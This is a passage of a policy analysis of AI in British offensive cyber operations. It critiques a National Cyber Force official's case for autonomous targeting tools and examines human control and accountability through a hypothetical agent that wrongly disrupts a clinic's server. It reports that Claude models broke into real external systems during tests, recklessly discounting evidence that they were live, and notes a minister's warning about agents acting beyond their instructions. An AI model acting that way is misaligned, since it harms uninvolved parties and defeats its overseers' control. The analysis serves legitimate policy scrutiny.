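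This material appears to contain no call for Britain to use more AI in offensive operations. That is weak evidence of what ministers think, because the NCSC advises on defence and would be unlikely to recommend attacks. The same facts could still support a case for more offensive AI. If defenders can't automate as quickly as attackers, disrupting attackers at source becomes more valuable, and the NCF might need AI to do it at sufficient scale.

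The case depends on AI-assisted operations reducing attacks on Britain, but neither the forecasts nor the Zero Energy result addresses whether they would. Disrupting one gang leaves a flaw in old equipment for the next gang to exploit, whereas fixing the flaw protects the equipment from everyone who might exploit it.

Chismon's blog post sets out an NCSC framework that the NCF could also use. Defenders can use it to judge how risky it is to automate an action, based on the action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Most of these criteria would suit an offensive agent just as well, and the NCF already lists predictability among its published commitments. Criticality would need rethinking, because a defender has reason to keep an untested agent away from the most critical system on a network, which may be the target in an offensive operation.

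## A serving official's case for autonomous tools, and the replies

One NCF official has argued in public for letting AI tools choose some of their own targets. The official, who signs as "DW", wrote the seventh and last chapter of the July 2026 collection by MacColl and colleagues. The NCF funded the collection and invited its staff to contribute, and DW's is the only chapter by a staff member. According to a disclaimer, the views are the author's own and do not reflect government policy. The chapter is therefore no evidence that the force has such tools or plans to adopt them.

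### Three imagined worlds of 2035

DW does not try to predict the 2030s. The chapter builds scenarios from two uncertainties: whether states or companies lead in technology, and how closely people and computers are joined. DW discards the combinations that seem implausible, which leaves three worlds:

- Companies set the standards after a war over Taiwan and a pandemic, and wealthy people link themselves directly to the devices around them.
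- China leads, and authoritarian governments watch whole countries through connected "Smart City" systems. New international rules on cyber sovereignty leave Britain little legal room for operations.
- Scandals have made the public wary of AI, but virtual models of real people exist, and the NCF might rehearse an influence operation on one.

In all three, leadership has shifted, and people make decisions faster and depend more on what computers show them. DW concludes that two of the NCF's three principles, "precise" and "accountable", need to change, and leaves the third, "calibrated", largely unchanged.

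The scenarios are weak evidence, since DW chose the uncertainties and assumed from the start that Britain would keep its technical ability. But the case for autonomous tools depends little on them, because its main premise is about missed targets, which are already a problem.

### The precision paradox

DW borrows the term "precision paradox" from Amos Fox, who wrote about conventional strikes. An operation built around one exact target has no fallback. If it misses, or the target moves out of reach, planners have to start target development all over again. DW thinks the problem may be worse in cyberspace, where a defender can close off a route within hours. AI tools that quickly adapted or tried again would reduce the problem.

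DW proposes replacing "precise" with "proportionate", meaning that the expected harm must not be excessive for the advantage sought. Operators would receive boundaries for what counts as proportionate, and within them could use autonomous tools that "rapidly switch from planned targets to emerging or fleeting proportionate opportunities". DW insists that this would not make operations indiscriminate and that planners would remain accountable to law and policy. DW does not say in the chapter who would set the boundaries or how specific they would have to be.

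The paradox is plausible, but DW gives no figures for how often British operations miss or how long replanning takes. To show that AI can speed up operations, DW cites a 2025 Anthropic report on the misuse of its models. But misuse by people who ignore the law is weak evidence of whether a tool can pick a lawful substitute target.

DW also links reducing delay to replacing the word "precise" in the doctrine, but the two are separable. The delay comes from new planning and new approval, and changing the word would shorten neither. Planners could keep "precise" and reduce the delay by approving several targets in advance.

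Precision and proportionality are also different requirements. An operation against the wrong company might still be proportionate if it did little harm. For armed conflict, the Ministry of Defence lists proportionality beside distinction, necessity and humanity, so dropping "precise" would leave the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets in place. But much of the NCF's work happens outside armed conflict, where its own promise of precision matters more.

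### Influence, control and coercion

DW would keep the principle of accountability but revisit the rules Britain holds itself accountable to. DW argues that if China or large companies increasingly write those rules, Britain needs positions that are "internationally defensible but operationally advantageous".

The boldest example is an influence operation. DW doubts that authoritarian leaders change course because their public is unhappy, and so suggests interfering with the information that reaches the leaders. If leaders saw their country mainly through connected computer systems, an operation might distort almost every channel at once, until they chose a course they would never otherwise have considered.

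DW accepts that this may be illegal. Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, set out the British position in 2022 that states may conduct routine influencing but may not coerce another state by depriving it of control over matters it is free to decide. DW cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's view that coercion can work through control as well as force, and a leadership that believes a false picture of events has arguably lost control. DW answers that Britain has said the law on intervention could "develop over time", and that governments already use sanctions to push other states to change policy.

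DW describes the current line carefully, but the case for moving it is weak. A government under sanctions knows what others want and can refuse and accept the consequences, while a government acting on false data doesn't know that anyone is influencing its decisions. Britain also can't change customary international law by restating its own view. If other states accepted the new reading, Russia and China could use it against British ministers.

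### What defence policy already allows

DW thinks British policy is not yet ready for such tools, and quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) as an example. In it, the ministry says that people can keep rigorous control of an AI system without always supervising it in real time. DW adds that the ministry frames this in terms of defensive activities.

That reading is too narrow, because the ministry makes the point about supervision in general terms and only its example is defensive. The example is a ship that must fire on incoming hypersonic weapons faster than a person could react. Earlier on the same page, the ministry says weapons that "identify, select and attack targets" need "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The second option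 is close to what DW proposes, so the policy is less of an obstacle than the chapter suggests.

The ministry still sets limits. It opposes systems that lack meaningful human involvement at any stage of their life. It forbids any use without clear lines of responsibility, and it tells the person who would be responsible to refuse a system unless they can exercise control that matches its risks. It does not explain how to judge whether human involvement suits the context. Article 36 complained in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* that the phrase "could mean almost anything".

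More detailed rules followed in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence called it the principal policy framework for adopting AI. One passage supports DW: the ministry accepts that an autonomous system's overall activity may be predictable even though "individual actions may not be". In return, JSP 936 imposes several duties:

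- teams must put constraints on the system's behaviour, which may be limits of place, time or function;
- they must re-examine how people exercise control whenever the context of use changes;
- they must withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until somebody at the right level has reviewed it.

Novel and contentious uses receive special attention. The most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, who is one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

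It is uncertain how far practice matches these rules. The ministry described JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. According to Pulse Augur, a site that summarises research automatically, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow similarly found in a 2026 paper that the framework needs more methods, guidance and organisational capability.

It is also unclear whether JSP 936 governs the NCF. JSP 936 binds all Ministry of Defence staff, including those in the NCF, but NCF operations run under GCHQ's legal powers. No public statement has turned up on which rules apply when a mixed team uses an AI tool, or on whether a tool that alters data counts as a weapon.

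Newer statements add little on human control. In October the Foreign Office repeated, in the parliamentary exchange *Armed Conflict* (Anderson and Kumaran, 2026), that Britain promotes "safe, legal and ethical" military AI, and listed its work at the United Nations and with NATO. That month *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) said that the new government had committed itself even more strongly to its ambitions for AI. In November Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticised the ministry's plans over human control and its failure to record civilian harm. Overton was writing about military targeting in general, but the complaint about records also applies to DW's proposal, because nobody can check whether past operations were proportionate without a record of the harm they did.

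### A hypothetical second target

Suppose ministers approve an operation to delay a terrorist group's release of a video by two days. The planned target is a server the group publishes from, but the group abandons it shortly before the release. The NCF's preset bounds allow an AI agent to act against any server the group publishes from, for no more than two days, as long as it deletes nothing and affects nobody else. The agent finds a second server that seems to qualify and disrupts it, but that server turns out to host a small clinic's appointment system.

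An officer authorised the bounds, and in that sense authorised the second action. But the agent, rather than a person, decided that the second server fell within them, and it was wrong. The NCF would formally have kept its promise of clarity about who signs off at any given point, because a named officer was responsible throughout. Whether that officer exercised any real control depends on how precisely the bounds described such a server before anyone knew it existed.

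Whether the operation's legal authority covers the second server depends on how that authority is worded. Under section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister authorises specified action against specified property, so a warrant that named only the first server would not cover the second. Section 7, which covers acts abroad, is looser and lets a minister authorise a described class of acts, or acts in the course of a described operation. An authorisation against "servers the group uses to publish" might well cover the switch, though the harm to the clinic could still breach its conditions.

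The officer who approved the bounds, the operator who started the agent, or the team that tested it might answer for the error. The Ministry of Defence warned in 2022 of a "responsibility gap" between AI systems and the commanders responsible for them, and its remedy is to assign each part of the risk in advance. This determines who must explain the mistake, but not whether it is fair to blame them if the bounds were reasonable and the agent misread the evidence.

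The agent could still count as predictable in the sense JSP 936 uses, since its general behaviour was foreseeable even if its choice of server was not. The test of control is harder to meet, because an officer who learns of the switch only afterwards can't stop it, and bounds on the agent help only if it stays within them.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

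An operator would therefore need limits that the agent cannot cross, as well as instructions that it should follow. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged the wider risk in October, when he told Parliament to prepare for incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions" and announced a specialist team to respond to major ones (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). His statement concerned protecting Britain and did not mention British operations.

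The example also shows a weakness in treating proportionality as a preset rule. Bounds can cap the harm an agent does, but proportionality compares harm with advantage, and the advantage varies by target. If the second server held only old videos, disrupting it would achieve almost nothing, and even slight harm to the clinic would be disproportionate. A person or a system therefore has to make the comparison again after the switch.

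A more cautious design would let the agent move freely among targets that people had already examined, but require it to ask an officer before moving to any other. This would remove much of the delay that worries DW. It would fail only when an opportunity closed before the officer could answer, and DW gives no evidence of how often that happens.

### The replies

Four other contributions to the collection are relevant to DW's argument, but only Conrad Prince and Andrew Dwyer, who wrote parts of the collection's conclusion, comment directly on DW's chapter.

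Charl van der Walt and three co-authors defend the principles DW wants to change, but come closest to DW's practical proposal. Their chapter concedes that the principles now make planning and approval more burdensome, and may push operators towards technical disruption because it is easier to justify and measure. They blame these problems on a narrow view of cyberspace. They argue that if leaders settled their intent, limits and delegated powers in advance, operators could act quickly "within pre-authorised parameters" without giving up precision.

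Van der Walt and colleagues take as their model the military practice of mission command, in which a commander explains the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. It works because the subordinates understand the aim and notice when an order no longer serves it. Van der Walt and colleagues are writing about human subordinates, and an AI agent may not deserve the same latitude. They can also judge how the NCF works from only a few publicised operations, so their claim that the principles can add strength is reasoned but unproven.

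Stefan Soesanto, former head of the cyber defence team at the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, and Wiktoria Gajos, a researcher there, take the opposite view of restraint. They warn that Britain's commitment to responsibility could become a strategic constraint in war, where "self-limitation invites exploitation". They support this with a model of six kinds of cyber campaign, from strikes on military assets to attacks on water supplies and hospitals. The model divides each campaign's 50 "intensity points" among the phases of a war.

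Soesanto and Gajos assigned the points themselves, so a planner can use the model to think about scarce effort, but not to show that a restrained country loses. They also acknowledge that the campaign against water, food and hospitals would violate every principle of the law of armed conflict, so Britain could not lawfully run it whatever the NCF's own principles were. Their warning is more persuasive for military targets that move quickly, where slow approval could waste a lawful opportunity. DW's autonomous tools would also be easiest to justify for those targets.

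Dwyer, an academic who co-founded Britain's Offensive Cyber Working Group, argues that growing automation, like involving more actors in cyber operations, raises the risk of effects that are "poorly accountable, imprecise and weakly calibrated". His point about calibration is the strongest, because an AI agent gets no clear signal of whether a terrorist now distrusts his colleagues or a government is about to retaliate. Dwyer cites no operation in which automation caused such a failure, and his argument about the number of actors applies better to private contractors than to a single agent under one NCF team. He asks how AI could be used responsibly under the NCF's principles but does not answer the question.

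Prince, a former senior British intelligence official, grants that states with few constraints have more options. But he replies that responsible behaviour separates Britain from Russia and China, and that democracies need it to win a "licence to operate" such capabilities. He somewhat overstates his disagreement with DW, who wants to keep the commitment to responsible operations but redefine the term. Prince also offers no evidence that public consent depends on the wording of the principles, which most people have probably never read. His point is stronger after an incident like the one at the hypothetical clinic, when ministers would find it much easier to defend an operation whose rules they had already explained.

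Prince therefore wants the NCF to explain publicly how its thinking has developed since 2023. RUSI has published a similar case for transparency by one of its Cyber Effects Fellows. Prince's request does not mention AI, but in light of DW's chapter, the force could start by stating whether an AI agent may ever act against a target that no person has examined.
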